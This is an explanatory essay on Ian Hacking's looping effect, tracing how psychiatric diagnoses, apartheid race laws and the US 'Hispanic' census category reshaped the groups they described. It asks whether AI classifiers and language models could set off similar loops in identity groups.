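# How AI classifications of identity can reshape the groups they describe

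## How can describing people change them?

In the looping effect, classifying people changes them, and those changes then alter the classification. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking named the effect in the 1990s, during a long study of psychiatric diagnoses and the patients who received them. His cases come mostly from medicine and schooling, where people do the classifying. Today software also classifies and describes people, often by gender, race, religion, sexuality or disability. People who share such a trait form an identity group if they or others treat the trait as part of who they are. AI would contribute to a looping effect if its labels and descriptions changed how members of an identity group live or see themselves, and later systems then described the group differently as a result.

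### The case of multiple personality

Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality, a condition in which one person appears to have several separate personalities, or "alters". In the lecture *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) described how the condition then changed. The first patients had two or three personalities, as their doctors expected, but within a decade the mean was 17. Having many alters became a standard symptom, and therapists came to see drawing out more of them as part of their job. They also looked for a cause and settled on sexual abuse in early childhood, which the patient had supposedly repressed. Patients who knew the theory then retrieved memories that fit it.

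The number of patients also grew. The Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds*, an essay that applies Hacking's ideas to software, reports only a handful of cases in the medical literature of 1970. Times Higher Education's *Tossed in an acronym salad*, a discussion of Hacking's work on the episode, puts the number in the United States at 6,000 by 1986. Some patients built a social life around the diagnosis. In 1991 Hacking went to a "split bar", a counterpart to gay bars that he had confidently said in 1983 could never exist.

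The classification changed again in 1994, when the American Psychiatric Association replaced multiple personality with Dissociative Identity Disorder. Clinicians stopped expecting patients to have a set of distinct personalities, and according to Hacking, patients stopped presenting that way.

This evidence comes from case history, and the rise from two or three alters to 17 may partly reflect how hard therapists looked for them. The London Review of Books' *Laying out the Moods* describes a therapy that encouraged the hidden selves to "come out" and take part in the treatment. Therapists who ask for more alters will probably record more of them. The split bar is better evidence that patients themselves had changed, though it doesn't show how many did.

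### A way to be a person

Hacking describes what happened in the 1970s and 1980s as "making up people", meaning that a new classification can create a new way to be a person. The phrase can sound like an accusation that the patients were faking or that the doctors had invented an illness. To avoid that dispute, Hacking separated two sentences. Sentence A is about existence: "There were no multiple personalities in 1955; there were many in 1985." Sentence B is about how people lived, and states that in 1955 "this was not a way to be a person". Nobody experienced themselves that way or dealt with friends, family and employers as that kind of person, but by 1985 some people did.

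Hacking thinks both sentences are true of multiple personality, but he expects endless argument over A. Believers in the diagnosis reject A because they think people with alters already existed in 1955 and doctors had missed them. Sceptics reject it because they think there were no real multiples in 1985 either. Both camps can accept B, and Hacking thinks the looping effect occurs through B.

High-functioning autism shows why Hacking needed the distinction. The psychiatrist Leo Kanner introduced the diagnosis of infantile autism in 1943, and for about thirty years it referred to a rare disorder with a narrow profile. Hacking typically used "high-functioning autist" to mean someone who had been an autistic child but as an adult had full or nearly full command of language and some remaining eccentricities. He calls sentence A, that there were no such people in 1950 and many in 2000, absolutely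 false. A few probably lived before 1950, though those around them thought they were intellectually disabled. He accepts sentence B, saying in a London Review of Books essay on the same material that he believes it is true, though in the lecture he calls it only "plausible enough". Nobody in 1950 could think of themselves as a high-functioning autistic person, or meet others on those terms.

The loop began with children whom doctors had diagnosed as autistic. A few of them acquired social skills, learned to understand what other people were thinking, and became adults who did not fit the existing concept of autism. Their development changed the concept. Other adults, who had never had a diagnosis, could then recognise themselves in it ("That's me!", as Hacking puts it), and the number of people classified as autistic grew rapidly. Hacking thinks that autism almost certainly has biological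 causes, but that the classification still created a new way of living with it.

The counts of autistic people do not show how much anyone changed. An early survey in Camberwell, London, found 4.5 cases per 10,000 children, and national surveys of American children, reported by Reuters in May 2006, found 57. Hacking points out that schools and health services had become more alert to the symptoms, and that experts had widened the criteria from a core set of symptoms to a spectrum. Either would raise the count even if the children had stayed the same.

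### Institutions, experts and engines

Hacking complains that philosophers, himself included, tend to write as if only a name and the people named were involved. He therefore sets out a framework of five interacting elements, and warns that their importance varies from case to case.

| Element | Multiple personality | High-functioning autism |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Multiple Personality Disorder | A new type within the autistic spectrum |
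| People | Unhappy people who felt unable to cope | People who saw themselves, or whom others saw, as fitting the type |
| Institutions | Clinics, a professional society, training weekends, television talk shows | Schools, health services and social services |
| Knowledge | The belief that early sexual abuse causes the disorder and that 5 per cent of the population has it | Changing beliefs about which symptoms count and what autistic adults can do |
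| Experts | Therapists and psychiatrists who accepted the diagnosis | Specialists from many fields, among them the psychiatrist Lorna Wing |

"Knowledge" here means whatever people accept as knowledge at the time. Mistaken beliefs about multiple personality affected patients as much as true ones would have. Experts may disagree, and a patient's future can depend on which one she sees. Hacking recalls a doctor in Ontario whose patient said she had multiple personality. He asked for her health insurance card, which had one name and one photograph, and told her that this was the person he was treating. Hacking thinks that if a doctor who believed in the diagnosis had treated her instead, she would very probably have become a very different kind of person.

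A category can affect people even if they never hear its name. Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, describes the "stim-free" classrooms in which schools once placed children they classified as hyperactive. The walls were bare, curtains covered the windows, the desks stood far apart and the teacher wore a plain black dress. Being classified as hyperactive changed these children's surroundings and daily routine, whether or not anyone explained the word to them. Hacking raises the possibility that such treatment made them different from the children whom earlier generations had called fidgety, but he offers no measurements.

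Research drives much of this interaction. In the London Review of Books essay, Hacking lists ten "engines" of the human sciences. Seven are used to discover facts: count, quantify, create norms, correlate, medicalise, biologise and geneticise. As a side effect, they change the people under study or the boundaries of the group. Hacking's example of quantifying is obesity. In 1998 the World Health Organization and various national bodies created two kinds of people from a continuous scale by defining overweight as a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) above 25, and obesity as an index above 30.

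The eighth engine, "Normalise!", covers treatments that bring people closer to the norm, such as behavioural therapy for autistic children. In the ninth, "Bureaucratise!", school authorities pick out children with developmental problems so as to help them, and their criteria then help to define autism.

The tenth, "Reclaim our identity!", is taken up by the people who were studied and managed under the other nine. Hacking's main example is homosexuality, which doctors had medicalised since the late nineteenth century. Gay pride and its predecessors won back some of gay people's control over the categories applied to them. When Hacking wrote, some autistic adults were talking about a liberation front that would make them the experts on their own condition. He thinks this kind of resistance causes many looping effects.

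### Acting under a description

A classification changes people in two ways, through how institutions treat them and through their own intentions. Hacking's account of the second way borrows from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Carrigan (2023), in *Anscombe on the descriptions under which actions are performed*, quotes her example of a man who, in a single action, is sawing a plank, sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. If he does not know that the plank is Smith's, he is sawing a plank on purpose but not sawing Smith's plank on purpose. What he does intentionally depends on the description under which he does it.

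Hacking adds that the descriptions available to people change over time. Because people can intend only what they have some way of describing, a new description makes new intentional actions possible. Hacking extends this point from actions to ways of being. People experience themselves as persons of one kind or another, and the kinds open to them depend on the descriptions in use.

Hacking takes a clear example, sexuality, from the French historian and philosopher Michel Foucault. In ancient Athens men had sex with men, and elaborate codes governed which acts were right. But as Hacking reads him, Foucault held that there were no homosexuals in Athens, because the idea of the homosexual as a kind of person, with a characteristic experience of himself, did not yet exist.

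Reijula (2021), in *Hacking, Ian (1936-)*, places Hacking's "dynamic nominalism" between two older views, realism and traditional nominalism. Dynamic nominalism is the view that a category and the people in it often come into being together and go on changing each other. Realists hold that classifiers only find categories that already exist, while traditional nominalists hold that classifiers give a common name to things that have no unity of their own.

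The argument explains how an identity becomes possible, but it does not predict who will adopt it, and some people will reject it. *Issues in the Rhetoric of Science* gives the hypothetical example of an American who reads an article about how individualistic Americans are, dislikes the description and starts cultivating communitarian values. The description has changed her too, and if enough Americans reacted as she did, it would become less accurate.

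### The two phases of the loop

*Capricious Kinds* (Laimann, 2018) divides the loop into two phases. In the first, people react to a classification by changing their behaviour or characteristics. Sociologists of crime had already described this as labelling theory. In the second, which labelling theory does not cover, the scientists or officials in charge of the classification notice that people no longer fit it and revise it.

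Her example, taken from Hacking, is schizophrenia, where the loop ran twice. When doctors first used the diagnosis, they emphasised "flat affect", a lack of emotional expression, and regarded hearing voices as a minor problem that also occurred in other conditions. Because nobody thought the voices mattered much, patients reported them freely. About thirty years later, when researchers drew up working criteria, they found the symptom in almost every patient and made it a major sign of the disease. Then the diagnosis fell out of fashion, and people who wanted to avoid it stopped reporting voices. Psychiatrists gradually gave the symptom less weight. On this account, the change in patients was at least partly a change in what they told their doctors. They may also have heard more or fewer voices, but the criteria would have shifted either way.

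The first phase can happen without the second. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, uses depression as an example. A diagnosis may change how a patient feels and acts while the criteria for depression, such as persistent sadness, stay the same. He argues that the loop closes only if a significant number of people change in the same direction, and by enough that the criteria or the stereotype no longer fit them. Tsou believes this happens much less often than Hacking implied. Even if Hacking is right, a study showing that a label changed people is evidence of only the first phase.

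### From the clinic to AI systems

Extending this theory to AI and identity groups takes it beyond the cases Hacking chose. He left race, sex and ethnicity aside in his British Academy lecture because these categories are far older and more entrenched than any science of them. But he still thought looping could affect them. He wrote in the same lecture that American slaves came to experience the stereotypes about them as true, and he described black power as an attempt at looping, because it sought to change both what the powerful believed about black people and how black people saw themselves. The age of these categories does make a new influence harder to isolate. If a chatbot describes women in a certain way, its effect is hard to separate from that of the many earlier sources that described them the same way.

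Machines came up only in passing. "Perhaps we will become aware of the ways in which machines are classifying us", Hacking wrote in 1999, and left the question to the future. A few terms are needed to take it up:

- A classifier is a program that assigns each item it receives to one of a set of categories, as when it marks a loan applicant "safe" or "risky".
- A recommender is a program that predicts what a user will want next from past behaviour and selects what to show accordingly.
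- A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text, as chatbots do.
- Training data are the examples from which such programs learn.
- A stereotype is a simplified picture of what the members of a group are like, which people apply to individuals whether or not it fits them.

These systems describe people in two ways. A classifier or recommender assigns a label, a category that the person may never see. A language model produces a portrayal, meaning whatever its outputs say or imply about the members of a group. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) separates a classifier's output from the decision that someone makes after consulting it, such as a doctor's decision to order further tests because a program has flagged a scan. Hacking's institutions and experts matter between the output and the decision, since the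 same label may have large consequences in one organisation and none in another.

Hidden labels raise a difficulty because people can't act under a description they don't have. The Cosmos Institute essay distinguishes overt classification, where people know the category, from covert classification, where they meet it only in how others treat them. A person whom everyone treats as an expert may start to behave like one without ever hearing the word. A recommender could work the same way by arranging what its users encounter, much as the bare classroom did. A chatbot can supply the words themselves, and the essay conjectures, without data, that someone who has asked a model for advice may later sort a new dilemma into the model's categories.

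Sociologists have already proposed loops between people and algorithms. *Technohybridism* (2026) sets Hacking's idea beside Airoldi's "machine habitus", a theory on which algorithms learn from data that bear the marks of a society's structure, reproduce that structure and shape their users' dispositions through their outputs. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes a similar traffic for language models, which learn from text that people have put online and then influence how people use words. For an identity group, the whole loop would need four links:

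1. **Portrayal or label.** An AI system describes or sorts the members of a group in a particular way.
2. **Uptake.** Because of this, members change how they see themselves or how they behave.
3. **Changed data.** The change leaves traces in what people write, click on or enter in records, and those traces become training data.
4. **Changed model.** A later system learns from the new data and portrays or labels the group differently.

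In the full loop, each link must cause the next. Two shorter loops can be mistaken for it. In a data loop, one model's outputs enter the training data of later models, so portrayals of the group can shift even though nobody in it has changed. In a social loop, a model's outputs change people, and their new behaviour changes how others describe the group, but no model is retrained.

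## Do such loops fix a group in place or keep it changing?

A loop can do either, depending on whether people move towards the way they are described or away from it. In his British Academy lecture, Hacking stresses change. He calls kinds of people "moving targets" because research on people changes them, and afterwards they "are not quite the same kind of people as before". Critics of stereotypes usually worry instead that a group will get stuck with a narrow description and its members will come to fit it.

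Such loops can do both, since a group may change for years until it matches its stereotype and then stay that way. Laimann points out that philosophers who call a kind of person "unstable" may mean that the people change or that experts' beliefs about them change. Either can happen without the other, as when people grow into a classification that nobody revises.

### Stabilising and destabilising feedback

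Laimann calls feedback stabilising if it moves people closer to their classification, and destabilising if it moves them away from it. Criminal labels are a standard example of stabilising feedback. The label may push someone into further crime, and officials may then take the new offences as proof that the label was right.

Khalidi (2009), in *Interactive Kinds*, similarly separates self-fulfilling classifications from self-defeating ones. People classified as child abusers may reject the label and change their behaviour so that it no longer applies. Hacking gives the lighter example of "hip" and "square", which became common names for kinds of people in white middle-class culture. Those at risk of seeming square did their best to be hip, and the hip moved on to something else, which destroyed both categories.

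Laimann's longest example concerns men and women. If people believe that the sexes naturally differ in character, ability and preferences, they bring up children and arrange institutions to suit that belief. Over time, women and men develop habits and skills that fit their circumstances. Observers see the expected differences and take them to be natural. Once scientists agree, the expectations carry more authority and the cycle starts again. John Stuart Mill had already argued in *The Subjection of Women* that an observer who sees only the result cannot tell how much of it comes from nature and how much from society. Laimann supports her account with research in social psychology, but she does not measure how much of any difference the loop produced.

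She also argues that stabilising feedback is harder to notice. Experts can see that something is wrong with a classification when people stop fitting it, but when people fit it well, the experts may feel sure they have understood the group, even if the classification helped produce the fit.

The philosopher Ron Mallon, whose 2016 account Laimann summarises, distinguishes three ways a label can bring people closer to its description. People may change on purpose, because the label makes some options more obvious or gives them a strategic reason to fit it. Their behaviour may change automatically, without a decision. Or the label may change their surroundings, as it did for the children in the bare classrooms. The philosophers Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen add that a label can affect people without their knowledge, for instance by changing what others expect. They also argue that researchers need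 to know the mechanism, because a pattern alone is not enough to predict what would happen in a different setting.

Mallon expects stabilising feedback to be more common and powerful than destabilising feedback. Vesterinen (2021), in *Identifying the Explanatory Domain of the Looping Effect*, reports that one of Mallon's reasons for thinking social roles last is that institutions and physical surroundings can support a role so firmly that people have little room to act differently, even after they learn that the role is a social product. Mallon concludes that researchers can usually learn about a group faster than it changes. Laimann doubts that stability is enough for this. Scientists who thought that differences between men and women were much the same in every society made unreliable predictions because they had not understood what kept the pattern stable.

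### Must people know their label?

Hacking originally thought that looping separated the human sciences from the natural sciences, since quarks do not react to being called quarks. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, objects that classification also changes plants and animals. Because the law classifies marijuana as illegal, people grow it in attics and wardrobes, which alters how the plants look. Farmers breed from the sheep and pigs that judges name "Best in Show", so later generations look different. Tsou adds that changes in marijuana have in turn affected its classification, because growers produced much stronger strains and botanists have had to fit them into their classifications. Most still recognise one species, but some now count three.

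The fullest example is the domestic dog, which Khalidi traces through a whole loop:

1. About 15,000 years ago, according to most estimates, people began to treat some wolves as tamer than others.
2. They kept the tamer animals and probably bred from them, whether or not they did so deliberately.
3. Over many generations the animals became tamer still. Owners also trained individual dogs by rewarding tame behaviour.
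4. The descendants differed so much from wolves, in body and behaviour, that people needed new categories, such as the dog itself and later the golden retriever and the Pekinese.

Researchers disagree about how the domestication of wolves began. Some think wolves first came to human settlements to scavenge, and others think people picked out the tame ones. Khalidi thinks domestication is an example of a loop in either case, because people's idea of a tame animal helped create tamer animals.

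Hacking first replied that a vaccine can kill tuberculosis bacteria but our words for the bacteria cannot. Khalidi answers that words alone never change people either, because a diagnosis changes patients only after doctors spread it and treat people according to it. Hacking's other reply, in *The Social Construction of What?*, was that when microbes change, it is not because they are aware of what people are doing to them, which on his view a genuine loop requires.

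Khalidi finds counterexamples in Hacking's own work. Hacking wrote that women refugees who speak no English may still acquire the characteristics of women refugees, as part of a group that others classify that way. Patients with multiple personality did not need to know the theory behind their diagnosis. Infants cannot respond knowingly to a label, but Hacking allowed that a loop could run through their families. He said much the same about autistic children. In a passage that Tsou quotes, Hacking defines interaction as the consequences of a classification for everyone in the class and for the people close to them.

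Cooper argues that even if every human loop required awareness, and only people respond to ideas about themselves, that would not put people outside natural science. Only bacteria respond to antibiotics, and nobody concludes that bacteria fall outside it. Hacking sometimes suggested that awareness matters because it makes people change faster. Cooper replies that this is only a difference of degree, and she doubts that people change faster than bacteria and viruses. Her doubt is reasonable, since Laimann reports that in some strains one bacterium can grow within thirty hours into a population in which every base pair of the genome has mutated thirty times.

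By the time of his lecture, Hacking had given up the idea that "interactive kinds" form a distinct class, though he still thought that classifications and people interact. He told Cooper that neither natural kinds nor human kinds are defined clearly enough for anyone to say whether they are distinct.

Awareness still affects how a loop runs. Khalidi notes that people who know what others are doing to them can respond within a lifetime, while domestication mostly took many generations. They can also respond in more detail, as in Vesterinen's example of a psychiatrist who diagnoses himself and adjusts his behaviour to every small revision of the criteria.

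### A trait and the status attached to it

Laimann thinks the real difficulty with human categories is that they are "capricious", meaning that the people in them behave in ways that existing theories do not predict. She argues that this happens because many of these categories have two parts. The base kind consists of the properties that define the category, and the status kind is the social position people occupy because others recognise them as members. For men and women, the base is biological sex and the status is gender, meaning the norms, privileges and constraints that come with being recognised as a man or a woman. A person can have one part without the other, since people may wrongly take a non-member for a member or fail to recognise someone who is one.

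Researchers often study the base and overlook the status. The base of unemployment, for example, is having no paid work while being available for it, and most studies of why unemployed people have worse health looked at its direct effects, such as lack of money or daily structure. O'Donnell and colleagues, whose 2015 study Laimann cites, found evidence that stigma also harms unemployed people's health. Researchers who ignore the stigma miss both a cause of poor health and a possible remedy, such as changing how the public sees unemployment.

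Even researchers who do study the status will struggle to predict its effects, because those effects can conflict. A man with a criminal record may resolve to obey the law, yet find that the record bars him from many jobs and makes illegal income more tempting. The status also varies with a person's other categories. Women of different races and classes have different social positions, so there may be no single status that all women share. The status can also change suddenly. Historians can debate why the Stonewall riots of 1969 in New York led to a movement that transformed the status of gay people, but they cannot rerun the events to test their explanations.

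Changes in status may also explain why patients with schizophrenia at first freely reported hearing voices and later stopped. Laimann argues that researchers who saw schizophrenia only as a set of symptoms or a brain disorder would have overlooked the changing medical beliefs that may have caused both changes.

### When people react without changing

Patients who stop reporting voices may still hear them. Vesterinen therefore separates reactions to a label's status from changes in the trait that the label describes. He combines this distinction with a second one, whether the people concerned and those around them think the label fits, and arrives at four cases:

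- The label seems to fit, and people react only to its status. The classification stays as it is.
- The label seems not to fit, and people react only to its status. Experts may modify the classification although the trait is the same as before.
- The label seems to fit, and the trait itself changes. People become more like their label, which Vesterinen calls congruence.
- The label seems not to fit, and the trait itself changes. People become less like their label, which he calls incongruence.

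Eating disorders show that it can matter how well people think a label fits them. Vesterinen describes a 1987 study by McLorg and Taub in which people with anorexia tended to deny their label openly, while people with bulimia found theirs more natural. The proposed explanation is that dieting seems less deviant than eating to excess and vomiting. By Vesterinen's reasoning, the bulimia label is more likely to produce congruence.

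Vesterinen's main evidence for congruence is Luhrmann and colleagues' (2015) comparison of patients with schizophrenia in the United States, Ghana and India. The American patients heard unusually harsh voices, while the voices heard in Ghana and India could be playful or give guidance. People in the West expect schizophrenia to be chronic and devastating. In Ghana and India, patients and their families often did not know or remember the diagnosis and understood the symptoms in terms of their own culture. Vesterinen takes this to suggest that the expectations attached to the diagnosis make the American patients' voices harsher. But the countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the label's effect.

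His examples of incongruence are diagnoses that spread from the West. According to research by Kitanaka, people in Japan did not commonly regard the moods that Western doctors call depression as an illness until the diagnosis arrived at the end of the 1990s. The diagnosis and its accompanying drugs then changed patients in unpredictable ways, which changed the Japanese understanding of depression again.

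### How often does a classification have to change?

Tsou gives a biological reason for his view that full loops are uncommon. An HIV diagnosis may leave a patient feeling stressed or stigmatised, but it does not change what HIV is or which symptoms doctors look for, because the category refers to a virus. Tsou believes that many human categories have a similarly stable biological basis. He includes schizophrenia, which puts him at odds with Hacking. He cites research showing that the symptoms of the most severe mental disorders vary less between cultures than those of milder ones. This is compatible with the findings on voices, since the same disorder could occur everywhere while the voices patients hear are harsher in some places.

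Loops can also change one part of a category and leave the rest alone. Tsou cites a large cross-cultural study of depression in which researchers found a common core of symptoms, including sadness, anxiety and lack of energy. But depressed people in China more typically complain of headaches and dizziness, while those in Western countries more typically complain of guilt. Tsou thinks looping may have helped create the Western form as a subtype, while depression in general stayed recognisable.

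He concludes that categories are more likely to loop when their typical features depend on social processes, such as imitating a stereotype or adopting a role. By that reasoning, a loop in an identity group would be more likely to affect its members' career choices or way of speaking than their inherited physical traits.

### Do race, ethnicity and sex belong here?

Hacking left these categories out of his lecture partly because of their age and partly because he considered the way empires sort their subjects "very much a matter of brute power". He wanted instead to study classifications that scientists investigate to learn about people.

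Yet Hacking introduces his framework with an ethnic example. At Persepolis, a city of the ancient Persian Empire, carvings on a staircase show 23 of the peoples whom King Xerxes ruled, each bringing its characteristic goods or animals as tribute. Hacking imagines that imperial officials sorted the population into these groups for their own convenience. Some of these peoples, he suggests, did not exist as peoples until the empire classified, organised and taxed them. Revolt would have united others, since they had to act together to throw off Persian rule.

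The tribute could then produce what Hacking calls a benign loop. According to a guidebook he quotes, craftsmen tried every year to bring the king finer articles than before. Better goods would have changed what each people was known for. The Ethiopians in the carvings bring tusks, and Hacking wonders whether they would later have brought elegantly carved ones. If so, they would have both lived up to their stereotype and altered it. This example only illustrates the idea, because the guidebook repeats an official story that Hacking reads "with irony". He offers Inuit soapstone carving and Aboriginal Australian art as modern parallels. Both combine traditional practices with shrewd marketing by dealers, and both are changing how outsiders see these peoples and how the peoples see themselves.

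Other philosophers have been more willing to include identity groups. Vesterinen holds that everyday categories loop as well as scientific ones, and that the two mix. For example, the category of the homosexual passed from law and medicine into everyday use. Khalidi describes two responses to the belief that homosexuality is not a disease. Some people became open about an identity they already had, while others came to see themselves as gay for the first time. Both responses would raise the number of openly gay people, but only the second changes how people understand themselves.

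There is no good reason, then, to exclude race, ethnicity or sex, but a claim that AI causes looping in such groups needs some things that Hacking's medical cases already had. Identifiable experts revise psychiatric diagnoses, but no single body revises what people believe about a race or a sex, so anyone making the claim must identify who or what updates the description, such as a company that retrains its model. They must also explain how the system reaches people, as the Persian tax collectors did, and which of those people's characteristics it changes. A chatbot cannot change anyone's ancestry, though it might change how others treat people of that ancestry or what those people expect of themselves. Finally, they must compare the AI's effects with what would have happened under older stereotypes alone.

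### Two senses of hardening

A group, or a portrayal of it, hardens when it moves towards a stereotype and becomes less varied. Suppose the stereotype is that women dislike mathematics, and that real women's liking for it, on a scale from 0 to 10, is spread widely around 5. The group hardens if women's ratings fall towards 2 and cluster there. The portrayal hardens if the women in a chatbot's stories increasingly rate mathematics at about 2, while real women's ratings stay spread around 5. If the average falls but ratings stay as varied as before, the group has moved towards the stereotype without hardening.

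Stabilising feedback does not always make a group more like its stereotype. Laimann compares people who have a label with what they would have been like without it. A label may only stop a group from drifting away from its stereotype, in which case its members look the same from year to year even though the label is affecting them.

A portrayal can also change while the group stays the same. Hacking recounts that when testers first gave IQ tests to women, the women averaged about 105, so the testers changed the questions until the average was 100. Reactions to status could also harden a portrayal without changing the group. If members of a religious minority stopped posting about their faith to avoid harassment, a model trained on the remaining posts might describe them more narrowly, even though their beliefs were as varied as ever. Conversely, a portrayal that already matches the stereotype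 could harden a group without changing itself, if members kept moving towards it.

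## What did censuses, diagnoses and school labels do to groups?

Governments, doctors and schools sorted people into groups long before software did. Some of their labels reorganised the lives of millions, while others had small effects that soon faded. Anyone who claims that AI is changing identity groups should explain why its labels would have large, lasting effects.

### Categories as infrastructure

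*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) describes categories as infrastructure, comparable to plumbing or electrical standards. People argue about a category while designing it, but once it is on forms and in databases, they stop noticing it and it becomes expensive to change. When the US government decided in 1997 to let people tick more than one race on federal forms, Bowker and Star expected the change to cost several million dollars.

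People may have to use a category even if they don't believe in it. Many American psychoanalysts reject the thinking behind the standard manual of psychiatric diagnoses, but insurers pay only for treatment described in its terms. One academic and her analyst discussed every year which diagnosis would look serious to her insurer without harming her if it leaked. They chose obsessive-compulsive, reasoning that no university would penalise an academic for it. Counts of such records would reflect the insurers' rules as well as the patients' illnesses.

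Bowker and Star call one result of this "convergence", which they define as "changing the world such that the system's description of reality becomes true". For example, if clinics record only physical symptoms and offer only physical treatments, schizophrenia can appear only as a chemical imbalance in the brain. This can happen without any change in the patients, because the clinics no longer collect evidence that would contradict the classification. In other cases, people change their lives to fit the classification.

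Bowker and Star use "torque" to describe how a classification twists a person's life when the two do not match. Tuberculosis patients, for example, had plans for work and family that conflicted with how long doctors, following their tests and rules, kept them in a sanatorium. Their most extreme example is apartheid in South Africa.

### Race classification under apartheid

Under South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950, officials assigned everyone to a racial group. Under the Group Areas Act, passed the same year, that group determined where people could live and work. The four main groups were Europeans, Asiatics, people of mixed race (whom the law called "coloured") and "natives", or Bantu. Officials had no scientific definition to rely on. In doubtful cases, boards judged people by their appearance and by whether others generally accepted them as white. Some officials felt people's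 earlobes or pushed a pencil into their hair to see whether it would stay.

About 100,000 people applied for racial reclassification in apartheid South Africa, and few succeeded. Bowker and Star describe the case of Sandra Laing, whose white parents raised her as white. When she was ten, her boarding school expelled her as coloured, and she could legally go on living with her family only as a registered servant. After two years of appeals, officials reclassified her as white, but this did not change how her neighbours saw her, and white parents still did not want her in their children's school. She later lived with a black man and applied for another reclassification so that the relationship would be legal.

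Convergence happened because the authorities treated how people lived as evidence of their race. A child whose parents were appealing against a coloured classification could not attend a white school, but if she enrolled at a coloured one, officials could use that against her. One girl in Cape Town studied by correspondence for eight years to avoid this. Others used the same rule to their advantage. Someone who hoped to pass as white might find a job where nobody looked closely at identity cards, move to a mixed neighbourhood and join a white church. After some years, that history could support an application for a white card.

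The classification also changed in response. In the early 1960s, white neighbours of David Wong, who was born in China to Chinese parents, swore that they accepted him as white, and officials had to register him as white. The government was outraged, and parliament amended the law so that people who stated their racial descent would be classified by it. The case shows both phases of Hacking's loop, since people changed their behaviour because of a rule and the authorities then rewrote it.

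There is less evidence that the people in these categories came to see themselves differently. In a survey published in 1975, most coloured respondents disapproved of passing as white, mainly out of loyalty to the coloured group. In studies from twenty years earlier, the usual objection had been that passing broke up families. This suggests that people had come to feel loyal to an official category. But the black consciousness movement was spreading in the same years and encouraged unity among African, Asian and coloured people, so it may have contributed more to the change than the label did.

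Apartheid shows how much a classification can affect people when police and courts enforce it. By 1985 South Africa's racial laws ran to more than 3,000 pages. We should not expect similar effects from an AI label that carries no comparable penalty.

### The making of "Hispanic"

In the United States, by contrast, some of the people concerned asked for a new category. In WNYC Studios' *Inventing ‘Hispanic’*, the sociologist G. Cristina Mora explains that in the late 1960s Mexican Americans in the Southwest, Puerto Ricans in the Northeast and Cubans in Miami had separate organisations and separate media. The Census Bureau mostly counted Mexicans and Puerto Ricans as white. Earlier Mexican American leaders had wanted this. According to Gonzalez (2019), in *The Invention of Hispanics*, a critical account from the conservative Heritage Foundation, they protested when the 1930 census made them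 a separate race, and had the change reversed. By the 1960s, however, activists found that being counted as white hid their communities' poverty. Mora describes what followed in three steps:

1. **Advocacy.** Activists asked President Johnson's administration for bilingual education and job training. Officials replied that these were regional problems for governors and mayors. The separate communities therefore began to present themselves as one national minority.
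2. **Negotiation.** Activists and the Census Bureau bargained over the category's name and boundaries. Officials rejected "Brown" because they feared that Native Americans and Filipinos would choose it too. Some Mexican American and Puerto Rican activists wanted to leave out Cubans, who were better off, but the bureau argued that a larger category would carry more statistical weight.
3. **Popularisation.** Spanish-language broadcasters wanted to show advertisers a large national audience. The company that became Univision urged viewers to fill in the census form and tick "Hispanic". Its talk show *El Show de Cristina* put Cuban, Mexican and Colombian families on the same stage, and presented being Hispanic as something that came with being Cuban or Mexican.

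The official steps to count Hispanics as a group took about a decade. *Defining Hispanicity*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that a question about Spanish origin went to a 5 per cent sample in the 1970 census, although the Census Bureau objected to letting people define their own ethnicity. Congress required the government to collect data on the group in 1976, a federal directive authorised the word "Hispanic" in 1977, and the question went to everyone in the 1980 census.

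By 2019 almost 61 million Americans identified as Hispanic or Latino. That number does not show how many had changed their view of themselves, because people can tick a box only if it is on the form. Comparing immigrants with their children is more informative. In the mid-1990s, researchers asked more than 5,000 children of immigrants in Florida and California about their race. These are the percentages of Latin American parents and children who called themselves white:

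| Family origin | Parents | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban | 93 | 41 |
| Colombian | 85 | 24 |
| Salvadoran, Guatemalan and Nicaraguan | about 67 | 20 |
| Dominican | about 31 | 14 |
| All Latin American | about 60 | 20 |

Many of the children chose "other" as their race, and 41 per cent of the young people in the survey who did so wrote in "Hispanic" or "Latino". *Defining Hispanicity* concludes that children whom schools classified as Hispanic came to believe they belonged to a racial minority. The children of Haitian, Jamaican, Asian and European immigrants generally gave the same answers as their parents, so growing up in America does not by itself explain the shift. Discrimination might explain it, and the survey cannot separate its influence from the label's.

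Pew Research Center surveyed 4,923 Hispanic adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Hispanics Are Divided on Whether Their Identity Helps or Hurts Them*. It found that 84 per cent had at some time called themselves Hispanic, Latino or something similar, but only 27 per cent used such a term most often. Another 53 per cent most often used a term that named a country of origin, such as "Mexican" or "Cuban American". Pew's *Hispanics and Their Views of Identity* (2012) found that 24 per cent preferred a term like "Hispanic", but the survey methods have changed too much to tell whether such terms have become more common.

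The classification has also changed to fit the people it describes. Official forms treated Hispanic origin as separate from race, but many respondents did not. The share of Hispanics who chose "some other race" rose from over a third in 1980 to nearly half in 2000. In 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the standards for federal statistics, adopted a single question about race and ethnicity. The loop took more than forty years and depended on activists, officials and broadcasters who each had their own reasons to keep it going.

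### False beliefs that come true

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the sociologist Robert Merton, is the best-known account of how a label can become accurate because people believe it. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His main example is a solvent bank that fails because depositors hear it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. In another example, white trade unionists excluded black workers because they believed that black workers broke strikes. With union jobs closed to them, some black workers took strikers' jobs, which seemed to prove the unionists right.

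Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at the start. When a teacher correctly expects a pupil to fail, the failure does not show that the expectation caused it. The same holds for an algorithm that predicts who will default on a loan.

In the 1950s and 1960s, labelling theorists applied similar reasoning to crime and mental illness. Howard Becker argued in *Outsiders* (1963) that an act becomes deviant when others apply a rule and a label to it. Edwin Lemert distinguished the first offence, which may have many causes, from "secondary deviance", in which people build their lives around the role others have given them.

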